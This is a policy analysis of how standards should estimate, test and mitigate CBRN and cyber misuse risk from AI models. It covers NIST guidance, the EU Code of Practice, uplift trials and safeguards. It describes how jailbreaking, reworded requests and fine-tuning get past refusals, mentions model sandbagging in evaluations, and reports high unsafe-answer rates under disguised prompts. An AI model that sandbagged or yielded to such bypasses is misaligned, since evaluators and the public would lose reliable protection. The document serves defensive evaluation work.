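Raman and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be useful but warn against relying on them alone. If each developer compares its model only with the latest rival, risk can grow with every release even though each increase looks small. Using invented numbers again, five successive models that each add 0.05 expected attacks would together add 0.25, the whole marginal risk in the example above. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw them once people have downloaded the weights.

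Comparing every new model with the same fixed baseline shows the total increase in risk, although it may assign a new model some risk that older ones have already created. Raman and colleagues note that the October 2024 safety policy of the AI company Anthropic referred to such a baseline, the information available on the web in about 2023. A standard could require this comparison to track the total, and a second comparison with current models to show what the new release adds.

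### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires providers to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, which an estimate of risk does not settle. Providers develop scenarios for each systemic risk, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity as a number, a range or a label such as "moderate".

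Providers must also divide each of the four specified risks, including CBRN and cyber offence, into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though providers may add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. For other systemic risks, providers may use other kinds of criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The provider outlines the safeguards each tier would need and explains why using the tiers keeps risk acceptable. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. These estimates give the AI Office some warning, since the provider must send it an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it.

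The EU Code of Practice also requires a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model improves after testing, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that users get past the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must reduce it before going ahead.

The Code does not specify where any tier begins or how large the margin should be, so two companies could follow the same procedure and set very different limits. The AI Office can compare their reasoning, but it has no common figure to hold them to.

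### The Berkeley thresholds

Raman and colleagues, who work at the University of California, Berkeley, propose such figures for CBRN weapons. They would regard a model as an intolerable risk if it were substantially more useful for an attack than sources such as the web or technical manuals. They suggest three ways to measure this, depending on what the developer has tested:

- The model raises the chance of success at any relevant stage of an attack by at least 25 percentage points.
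- It raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of an attack plan by at least 25 percentage points.
- It takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert performance, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 percentage points.

These thresholds are deliberately set below the level considered severe, at which a non-expert performs like an expert. The gap is meant to leave a margin for error, especially for open-weight models, which people can modify after release. Small effects would not count as intolerable, partly so that developers aren't punished for running tests sensitive enough to find them.

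A threshold in percentage points can miss a larger proportional increase in risk than one it catches. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model raises success at one stage of an attack from 40% to 65%. This meets the 25-point threshold and, if nothing else changes, makes the whole attack about 1.6 times as likely to succeed. A rise from 2% to 20% at the same stage would make the attack ten times as likely to succeed but would fall short of the threshold. The halfway test might catch the second case, but only if the developer had also measured how experts perform.

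The figure of 25 points is also not derived from expected harm. Raman and colleagues describe it as provisional and roughly equivalent to a warning level that Anthropic already used. They ask for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and the figure is best read as a starting point for discussion.

Their cyber thresholds contain no numbers. A model would cross a threshold if, for example, it could help create new or highly sophisticated attacks, or if it changed attackers' methods faster than defenders could respond. They think it may be appropriate to draw a firm line earlier for CBRN than for cyber, because software patches are usually quicker and cheaper than new physical defences.

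### Should a standard set the limit?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the EU said they intended to do the same. Standards committees therefore have to decide whether to set thresholds themselves or leave that to each company.

Raman and colleagues argue against letting industry set the risk thresholds, because a company that profits from a release has a reason to accept more risk than the people who would be harmed, and because different countries can absorb different losses. They also want thresholds precise enough that independent evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. They cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

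NIST leaves the limit to each developer. The main argument for this is that measurement is still immature. A model may do well on a test but be of little use in a real attack, so a fixed score could block a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Developers could also adjust their tests to stay just below a published limit.

The two sides also disagree about whether benefits can offset risk. Under the NIST guidelines, a developer may accept more risk if the expected benefits of its model increase. Raman and colleagues treat an intolerable risk as one that no benefit can justify. This disagreement is about who may impose a risk of mass death on others and for what reason, so a committee can't settle it with better tests. That decision belongs with governments more than with technical experts or companies.

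On current evidence, a standard could reasonably specify the baseline, the types of actor and how developers report uncertainty. It could also set a provisional score above which a developer must carry out more thorough tests or get an outside review. An error in this trigger would be far less serious than an error in a final limit on release. A single figure for acceptable risk would be premature while estimates like those in the worked example can differ by a factor of 35.

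### Which capabilities should a standard name?

In December 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research group that works on pandemics and biological weapons, urged NIST's AI institute to clarify which models were likely to have "capabilities of concern" that require safeguards. The request, made in the centre's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024), was about specialised chemical and biological models, which the misuse guidelines leave out. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) had already addressed which capabilities should come first.

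The centre commented on the second draft of the guidelines in March 2025. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025) praised the new biological appendix but asked for more detail, including a link between levels of risk and particular safeguards. They did not ask for a full public list of dangerous capabilities, but singled out two: help with recreating extinct pathogens, to which people may have no immunity, and help for non-experts in using specialised biological models, which are often hard to operate. They also wanted NIST to extend the guidelines to the largest specialised models, because they expect these to pose the greatest risk of new pathogens.

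Hanke and colleagues also asked NIST to give accidents more prominence. They expect well-intentioned users to cause a significant share of the harm, for example by following a model's instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. They base this on the history of risky research and the large number of legitimate users, but have no data on accidents involving AI. The concern is plausible, but addressing it would extend the guidelines beyond deliberate misuse and require separate threat profiles for careless researchers.

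Naming capabilities would help developers know what to look for, particularly small ones without biosecurity experts. It would also let outsiders check whether a company had assessed the most serious risks. But a precise list could show an attacker which problems are worth solving, and even facts that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination.

NIST suggests that developers can usually publish their methods, including their general framework, their categories of actor, the factors they used to set priorities, and how they chose their experts. They may need to share findings with a smaller audience, including detailed threat profiles, risk estimates for particular scenarios, newly discovered routes to harm, and information about specific pathogens. For cyber misuse, NIST encourages developers to share their full analysis where possible, because defenders can correct mistaken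 assumptions and use the results.

Hanke and colleagues agree that some biological information should stay restricted. They add that anyone who holds it should meet suitable cybersecurity standards, since a collection of assessments containing it would be valuable to a hostile state or group. A published standard could still name broad capabilities, such as help with recreating extinct pathogens, while a government body keeps the detailed scenarios and shares them with vetted developers and evaluators. Companies that haven't been vetted would have to work from the public version, and developers in countries without such a body might have no one to ask for the detailed scenarios.

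## How are dangerous capabilities to be tested?

A risk estimate depends on evidence of what a model can do for an attacker. Under the fourth objective of its misuse guidelines, NIST asks developers to collect this evidence through tests, or "evaluations", during training, after training and when they build the model into a product. The tests range from quizzes that a computer marks in minutes to experiments in which volunteers spend weeks in a laboratory. Realistic tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous to run, but cheaper ones reveal little about real attacks.

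### Tests for chemical and biological risk

The guidelines describe four common types of test for chemical and biological misuse. One is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions, usually hundreds or thousands, that a computer puts to the model and scores. Automated benchmarks are quick and cover many topics, but a model can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions correctly by ruling out implausible options. NIST therefore advises developers to write convincing wrong answers and to compare the results with those from an open-ended version of the test.

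Assistant tasks test how well a model gives practical help, from answering a short technical question to giving instructions for a complete procedure. Experts mark the answer for accuracy, completeness and whether it would work in practice, often giving partial credit. Using another AI model to mark answers costs less but may introduce further errors.

In an expert assessment, specialists such as virologists question the model freely, as a malicious user might, and judge how useful its answers would be to such a user. They may find dangers that no prepared test question covers. But two experts can judge the same answer differently, so results are hard to compare unless all the experts use the same format and criteria.

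An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Some studies use computer-based tasks, some ask people to plan an entire attack without carrying out any of it, and some involve real laboratory work. NIST considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert assessment because they measure what people achieve with the model. They also come closest to measuring marginal risk, since the group without the model supplies the baseline. A high benchmark score does not show whether people could have found the same answers with a search engine.

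A badly designed uplift study can still mislead. Participants should resemble the actors in the threat profile, have time to practise using the model, and take a skills test at the start, since people judge their own abilities poorly. The groups must not share information. NIST also suggests recording speed and confidence as well as success, and examining the best performers closely. A model that enables a few capable people to carry out successful attacks could be a serious risk even if it barely changes the average result.

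### How close is the test to real misuse?

The guidelines distinguish five relations between a test and the misuse it is meant to predict.

| Relation | What evaluators do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | Use essentially the same task as an attacker | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system |
| Safe proxy | Use a harmless task that requires the same skills | Helping someone make a harmless agent that resembles a dangerous one |
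| Subtask | Test one step of a longer chain | Helping novices with a single difficult laboratory step |
| Similar capability | Use a different task that experts think requires related skills | Studying how much the model helps scientists in ordinary research |
| Simpler task | Use a task that is clearly easier than the misuse | Finding flaws in short pieces of code |

A test that closely matches the dangerous task gives the most direct evidence, but for biology NIST usually prefers a safe proxy. The result then depends on a judgement that the proxy is as hard as the dangerous task, so developers should write down their assumptions, use more than one proxy, and have scientific and security experts check the comparison. Even a good proxy leaves out some of the difficulty of a real attack, such as getting supplies without attracting attention, since participants in an approved study can order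 them openly.

Testing a model on subtasks gives stronger evidence when the model fails than when it succeeds. If the model can't help with one essential step, it probably can't help with the whole chain. If it can, the attacker still faces the other steps. This reasoning fails if the attacker can get past that step another way, for example by recruiting someone with the right skills.

### What can a cheap test rule out?

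NIST suggests that developers start with automated or other inexpensive tests and move on to more precise ones if the results are unclear or worrying. This order makes sense because inexpensive tests are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. An easy biology quiz is well within the abilities of a dangerous model, so 98 of these 100 pass. Of the 900 harmless models, half also pass, because knowing textbook biology doesn't make a model useful to an attacker. The results are:

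- Of the 452 models that fail, 2 are dangerous, or about 0.4%.
- Of the 548 models that pass, 98 are dangerous, or about 18%.

A model that fails the test is very unlikely to be dangerous. Passing raises the probability of danger from 10% to 18%, which justifies a better test but would be a poor reason to block a release.

This method of clearing a model stops working once nearly every model passes the quiz, because the results no longer separate harmless models from dangerous ones. NIST noted in January 2025 that leading models often matched human experts on the simpler chemical and biological tasks, which limited the value of those tasks. Cheap tests are therefore most useful for weaker models, and developers of the most capable models usually have to run expensive ones.

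Developers can also save effort by comparing a new model with one whose risks they already understand. In NIST's example, a laboratory study has found that model A gives substantial help with making a virus. Model B scores much lower than A on questions about laboratory problems, so its developer might conclude that the risk from B is manageable. This inference is weak, since B could be less dangerous than A and still too dangerous to release. The inference would be much stronger if the study had found A to be safe.

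The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets a provider skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a safe reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. A weakness is that a model already on the market when the Code came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full risk assessment, provided there is no good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

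### Drawing out a model's best performance

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to make it succeed. In the example above, suppose poor prompting makes 30 of the 100 dangerous models fail, while the results for harmless models stay the same. Then 30 of the 480 models that fail are dangerous, or about 6%, which is 14 times the earlier figure.

"Elicitation" means getting the best performance from a model. Evaluators can improve the prompts, allow more computing time, give the model software tools, or train it further on similar tasks. In joint pilot studies by the US and UK AI safety institutes, models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could run code and use biology software. For cyber tests, NIST recommends practising on a separate set of similar tasks, reading the records of failed attempts, and correcting the problems that caused them.

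A model that refuses to answer can look incapable. The EU Code of Practice therefore requires providers to give evaluation teams appropriate access to the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. Separate tests are needed to find out whether a determined user can get around the refusals. Providers must also reduce the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it can during an evaluation.

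Even careful evaluators have less time with a model than its users will have after release. Attackers and security researchers will build new tools around it and share what works. NIST asks developers to allow for the gap between test results and later performance when they interpret their results, and suggests that they forecast how much performance could improve. It acknowledges that good methods for estimating this gap do not yet exist.

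Tests can also overestimate a model's capabilities. If the training data included the test questions, the model may score well by repeating answers it has already seen. Developers can reduce this "contamination" by keeping test questions private and measuring any overlap with the training data. For chemical and biological risks, underestimating a model's capabilities is probably worse than overestimating them, and NIST advises developers to err on the side of caution when their tests disagree.

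### Tests for cyber misuse

Cyber tests can safely come much closer to a real attack. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A computer can score the result. Evaluators can also give the model code with known flaws and count how many it finds.

Many of these tasks come from competitions for students or security professionals. They are smaller and simpler than real software, and their designers made sure each one can be solved. NIST therefore warns against treating a score as a direct measure of what a model could do to real systems, and recommends using the tasks for comparison. If a new model does worse than existing public models, it is unlikely to be much better than them at finding real vulnerabilities. If it can't solve tasks that experts finish quickly, it probably can't manage real ones that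 take experts far longer.

A simulated network, or "cyber range", tests whether a model can link many actions into a complete attack. The model may have to get into one machine, keep its access, move on to others and avoid common defences. In January 2025 NIST wrote that few benchmarks simulated whole networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a cyber range in which the attack takes 32 steps.

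Long simulations can reveal progress that is hard to see in tests of separate tasks. If a model has a 95% chance of completing each of 32 independent steps, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing the attack is 0.95³², or about 19%. If its success rate on each step rises to 98%, that chance rises to about 52%. Single-step tests would show a gain of only three percentage points. In practice a model can often retry a failed step, which would raise its chance of completing the attack in both cases. Active defenders would lower it, so a result from an undefended range is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a closely watched network.

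Evaluators also need to cover enough kinds of attack, because a model that is good at finding one type of software flaw may be poor at finding another. Models tend to do better with more attempts or more computing time, but both add to the cost, and a result that costs more than any attacker would pay may not represent a realistic threat. Tests of social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving up access, are less developed because they require human participants.

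### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most realistic public evidence on biological uplift. The experiment, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether chatbots help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. It used harmless materials, which made it a safe proxy in NIST's terms, and divided the work into subtasks.

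The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 people to have access to the internet only. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots before learning which group they were in.

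Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

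The main outcome was whether participants completed the three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The other results were slightly more favourable to the chatbots. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the chatbot group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The chatbot group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

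The chatbots often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the chatbot group became less confident in the chatbots, while the group without them became more convinced that they would have helped.

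### What could the trial have detected?

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. It depends on the number of participants and on how often they succeed. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.645 + z)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The figure 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% significance level, and z is 1.28 for 90% power or 0.84 for 80% power.

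Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. The formula gives 72 people per group for 90% power, close to the 75 they aimed for. But only 6.6% of the internet group completed the sequence. With that baseline and about 76 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if chatbots raised the success rate to at least about 20%, three times the baseline. Detecting a doubling to 13.2% would have taken about 250 people per group.

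The researchers estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect. A rise of 25 percentage points, the Berkeley threshold for intolerable risk, would almost certainly have shown up. But a doubling of the success rate could easily have gone unnoticed, and it would double the expected number of successful attacks if nothing else changed.

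To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that chatbots make people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the test they had planned. The evidence best supports a modest benefit, but it's still possible that there is none.

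The trial may overstate the danger because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain any materials. It may also understate the danger, because a committed attacker could train for much longer than the four hours participants received, and developers have since released stronger models. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The industry's Frontier Model Forum, one of the funders, had a seat on the advisory board, but this is unlikely to have affected the result because the researchers registered the main outcome in advance and used blind assessment.

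A standard could hardly require a trial like this before every release. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, during which OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, and the results appeared six months later. NIST suggests a more practical approach, in which a developer would run a laboratory study once a year and use it to design cheap benchmarks for the skills that mattered most. In this trial, those would include choosing the right materials and noticing a wrong sequence.

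### Uplift in planning an attack

Most uplift studies test only planning, which is cheaper and safer to study than laboratory work. Early studies mostly found no uplift. In one experiment by the research organisation RAND, 15 teams planned biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot from 2023. The chatbot made no significant difference to how workable the plans were.

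A more recent study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), covers all four CBRN fields. It sets out criteria for deciding whether a model gives "material uplift", meaning an improvement that is statistically significant and large enough to matter. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, then applied the criteria to a model before its release.

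Participants planned an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties. In most fields, they had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group had a chatbot from the start, a second had only a search engine, and a third planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with a chatbot on the second. Experts who did not know which group a plan came from scored its accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

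Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Experts sometimes rated the instructions in chatbot-assisted plans as equal to a specialist teacher's, even in fields with no confirmed uplift. A test of only the quality of a model's answers could therefore have raised concerns that the comparison with a search engine did not support.

The radiological result suggests a gap in the NIST misuse guidelines, which have no appendix on radiological weapons. The result comes from one study, and better plans on paper may not lead to more successful attacks, but it is a reason not to assume that biology will always be the first field in which models meaningfully help attackers.

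Some of the improvement the study measured in existing plans may have come from having more time rather than from the chatbot. The third group had a second day as well as a chatbot, and no group had a second day without one. The comparison between people who started with a chatbot and people who started without one does not have this problem.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Under the NIST guidelines, developers choose their own tests. Providers that sign the EU Code of Practice must carry out evaluations before they put a model on the market. These evaluations must be at least state of the art, suit the risk in question, and include some open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. Quick automated checks at other points in the model's life do not have to meet the same standard.

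The Code defines rigour in three parts. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is accurate for the test itself, which may require a large enough sample, adequate statistical power and repeated runs. It has external validity if the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. It is reproducible if other researchers can get consistent results with the same data and methods.

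Providers must match the elicitation skills of the attackers in their risk scenarios. If a scenario involves a well-funded criminal group, a few simple prompts from an employee would not be enough. Providers must also test the model with the kinds of tools it is likely to have once deployed.

Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the field, shown for example by a PhD or three years of relevant work. They must also have enough staff, computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A laboratory study like the one by Hong and colleagues would take about twice as long, not counting the time to recruit participants and analyse the results.

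Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or the provider searches early and can't find a suitable evaluator. A provider that can't find one must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

These duties are stricter than anything in the NIST guidelines, but the Code does not name a benchmark or set a score. Phrases such as "state of the art" let the requirements rise as methods improve. They also leave room for dispute over whether a test was good enough, especially in fields where experts don't yet agree on a method.

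### How should developers report their tests?

A published score means little if readers don't know how the developer obtained it. Most leading developers describe their safety tests in a model report, also called a system card, but the amount of detail varies.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a common format for reports on chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist when writing reports, and outsiders can use it to judge published ones. Although its full title includes the word "standard", it is not a consensus standard. The first version concentrates on benchmarks, so it is less useful for reporting uplift studies.

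*STREAM* lets readers check whether the evidence in a developer's report supports its conclusion. It does not set a pass mark for the model, so a developer could meet every criterion while reporting alarming results. Gupta and colleagues write that no single report from before its publication met all the criteria. A companion study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), compared three reports from spring 2025 with the checklist. The developers could not have known the criteria when they wrote those reports, so the comparison shows practice before *STREAM*, not how developers responded to it.

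The EU Code of Practice requires providers to send the AI Office all evaluation results that bear on a model's systemic risks and to describe the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any comparison with human performance. They must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples could show, for example, that a low score came from software errors or refusals rather than a lack of ability.

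A public report lets any expert point out a mistake, but developers may have to leave out details that would help an attacker. A regulator can see those details in confidence, but it may not have enough specialists to examine them. NIST suggests publicly reporting information such as the size of an uplift study, its power calculation, the experts' backgrounds and the number of test runs. Developers have little security reason to omit this information, since it would not normally reveal anything dangerous.

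### Is measurement ready for firm requirements?

Industry has questioned whether these methods are mature enough to support detailed rules. In its comments on the first draft of the NIST guidelines, the Software & Information Industry Association asked NIST to recognise the limits of current methods for measuring misuse risk, give technical guidance where it exists, and label the remaining practices "aspirational". It also warned that unrealistic expectations could hold back innovation and expose companies to legal risk. Even a voluntary guideline can create legal risk if a regulator or court later treats it as a measure of reasonable conduct.

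The second draft partly addresses the objection. Its new appendices give technical advice on measurement, and the main text tells developers to take into account that some methods are immature. It also lists the unreliability of test results among the main difficulties of managing misuse risk. NIST adds in a footnote that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science, in which case the practices may mainly be a way to make progress towards them.

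NIST did not adopt the label SIIA asked for. The footnote applies to the guidelines as a whole and does not identify which practices lack a reliable method, so a company reading the draft can't tell which recommendations it could reasonably be expected to meet in full today.

The trial by Hong and colleagues supports part of SIIA's case. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with chatbots would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. A rule that inferred danger directly from benchmark scores could have overestimated the risk in the same way. But immature measurement also makes it harder to show that a model is safe, so it can't justify testing less. The immaturity of measurement is a better argument against fixed pass marks than against duties to test carefully and report the results.

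A consensus standard could make the distinction that SIIA wanted without using the word "aspirational". Its drafters could write "shall" for practices that developers can already follow, such as reporting sample sizes, describing how they elicited the model's abilities and measuring uplift against a control group, and "should" for practices that still depend heavily on judgement, such as converting a test score into the probability of an attack.

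## What is to be done in training, and how well do refusals hold?

A developer that expects its model to be useful to attackers can change the model itself or put controls around it. In an appendix to its misuse guidelines, NIST suggests four ways to change the model: filter the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, train it so that its safeguards are harder to remove, and make it unlearn harmful information. Filtering and unlearning reduce the model's knowledge, while refusal training leaves that knowledge in place and changes only how the model responds.

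NIST gives no figures for how well any of these measures works. It suggests using safeguards at several stages of development, and warns that some may have drawbacks, such as expense, less access to the model for researchers and less privacy for users.

### Filtering the training data

A general-purpose model learns from an enormous collection of data, much of it copied from the web. Developers can filter out dangerous material before training starts, to keep the model from gaining harmful capabilities that a cleverly worded request could bring out. NIST's examples of material to remove include biological sequence data and, in the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, data on viruses and toxins.

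NIST lists two ways that filtering training data can fail. A model may infer some of the missing information from related biology left in the data, and someone who steals the model's weights can train it on the excluded data. Filtering also does not block information that reaches the model after training, for example through a search tool.

The size of the collection also makes filtering difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion documents include 100,000 dangerous ones. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous documents and wrongly removes 1% of the others would leave 5,000 dangerous documents and remove about 10 million harmless ones. It would probably remove a disproportionate share of ordinary virology, because those documents most resemble dangerous virology.

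Legitimate users in the same fields therefore lose the most when such data is filtered out. A model trained on little data about viruses may be less useful to someone developing a vaccine, and one trained on little data about toxins may be less useful to someone treating poisonings. Removing descriptions of software flaws would probably make a model worse at helping programmers avoid them. None of NIST's examples of data to filter come from computer security.

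The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes data filtering among its examples of safety measures. Its only example of data to filter is records of a model's reasoning that misrepresent how the model reached its answer, not data about weapons.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue compiled by the AI Standards Lab, a research group, for standards committees to copy from. It describes "data cleaning" in layers, from simple rules to statistical searches for unusual items, in an entry mainly about faulty or deliberately corrupted data. Elsewhere, it gives filtering as an example of a barrier that could keep a model from providing information on biological weapons.

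Developers have to choose a filter before they can test the finished model. If the filter turns out too weak or too strict, correcting it properly means repeating much of the training. NIST asks developers to publish their filtering criteria where possible, which would let outside experts judge what material a model is likely to have missed in training.

### Refusal training

Refusal training usually takes place after a model's main training. The developer pairs harmful requests with the responses it wants, such as a polite refusal or a safe alternative. It often adds harmless requests that look similar, with helpful answers. It then trains the model further on these examples, a step called fine-tuning. If this works, the model also refuses harmful requests that were not among the examples.

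Refusal training works best against people who ask for dangerous help openly and give up when the model declines. It works less well against people who keep trying to get past the refusals, usually called "jailbreaking", because the model still has the knowledge. NIST calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and notes that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply when someone rewords the request.

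Developers can use adversarial training, in which they find inputs that make the model fail and train it to respond correctly to them. Gipiškis and colleagues write that these inputs can come from experts, ordinary users or other AI systems. They also list a known problem, "robust overfitting", in which further training makes a model less resistant to attacks it has not seen.

The EU Code of Practice gives fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests or answer unhelpfully as one example of a safety measure. Providers must tell the AI Office which topics they intend the model to refuse. They must also describe the limitations of their safeguards and compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place to its risk when evaluators draw out its full abilities. If the difference is large, the provider's case for releasing the model depends heavily on the safeguards.

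### Making safeguards harder to remove

Fine-tuning can remove refusals as well as create them. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that altering a published model for harmful purposes takes far less time and money than training one from scratch. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data may also accidentally make it more likely to give harmful answers. Developers face the same problem if they let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, even if they don't release the weights.

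Tamper-resistant training is meant to make it harder to remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning. In one approach, the developer simulates this attack during training by fine-tuning a copy of the model to remove the safeguards, then uses what changed to adjust the original so that the same attack works less well. A related idea is to make harmful changes difficult while leaving the model easy to adapt for other purposes. In practice, it may be hard to block harmful changes without also hindering legitimate ones. A laboratory adapting a model to its own chemistry data, or a security firm training one on its own incident reports, could find that these changes are difficult too.

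Gipiškis and colleagues list both approaches as "experimental", their label for measures that have shown some effect in research but whose drawbacks are not yet well understood. The label could matter for European standards because the Commission, in its request for AI standards, defined the "state of the art" as accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include research at an experimental stage. A committee following that definition would struggle to justify requiring tamper-resistant training.

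The EU Code of Practice nevertheless requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust to attacks such as fine-tuning. How robust they must be depends partly on how the provider releases the model. A provider that publishes the weights of a dangerous model would therefore need strong protection against fine-tuning, but methods for this are still immature. It might find it easier to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

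### Unlearning

Unlearning means removing particular information from a model that has already learned it. It would be useful when tests reveal a dangerous capability the developer did not expect, or when a filter has missed something.

NIST lists exact and approximate unlearning among its methods. Exact unlearning produces the model that would have resulted from training without the unwanted data. The simplest way to do this is to remove the data and train again, which amounts to late filtering and is very expensive for a large model. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model until it behaves as if it had not been trained on the data. This costs much less but gives weaker assurance, since the model may still contain the information and only have stopped revealing it.

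NIST also lists "zero-shot learning", which normally means handling a task without having seen examples of it. NIST probably meant zero-shot unlearning, which removes information without access to the original training data. A final version of the guidelines should correct this, because a developer who took the term literally would look up the wrong research.

A developer can check approximate unlearning by fine-tuning the model briefly on related material. If the lost ability returns much faster than a model without that knowledge could learn it, some of the knowledge was probably still there. Unlearning can also remove too much. Facts about how a disease spreads help both attackers and public health agencies, and many chemical reactions are useful for making both medicines and poisons. In security, a model that has lost the knowledge of how attackers exploit a flaw can hardly explain why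 the flaw is serious.

The following table compares how the two other documents treat the measures on NIST's list.

| Measure | What it should stop | EU Code of Practice | AI Standards Lab catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The model learning dangerous material | Example of a safety measure | "Data cleaning"; also an example of a barrier against biological misuse |
| Refusal training | The model answering harmful requests | Example of a safety measure | Warns that too much safety training causes needless refusals |
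| Tamper-resistant training | Later fine-tuning that removes safeguards | Safeguards must be robust enough against fine-tuning attacks | Experimental measure |
| Unlearning | The model keeping dangerous knowledge | Not among the examples, but could count as an "emerging" measure | Related experimental measure: changing how a model represents a fact internally |

### How often do models refuse?

The simplest way to check a model's refusals is to send it dangerous requests and count the unsafe answers. Kumar, Birur and colleagues did this with ten commercial models in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025). The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, and presented their results at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

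The researchers wrote 200 requests, 50 for each of the four CBRN fields. Equal numbers asked for facts, explanations of a process, new ideas and guidance on making something. The researchers sent each request to every model directly and in two disguised forms. Two people rated each answer as safe or unsafe, and their ratings agreed closely.

The median rate of unsafe answers across the ten models was 33.8% for direct requests, 51.5% with the weaker disguise and 86.0% with the stronger one. Chemical requests produced unsafe answers most often, with a median of 71.3%, followed by biological (65.7%), radiological (58.2%) and nuclear requests (55.1%). Eight of the ten models gave unsafe answers to more than 70% of requests to make a dangerous material more harmful.

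The models differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave unsafe answers to between 2% and 28% of requests, depending on how the request was presented, and Mistral Small to between 89% and 96%. Testing only direct requests would also have made some comparisons misleading. Llama 4 Maverick gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4.1 to direct requests (17% against 27%), but the two were nearly equal under the stronger disguise (86% and 84%).

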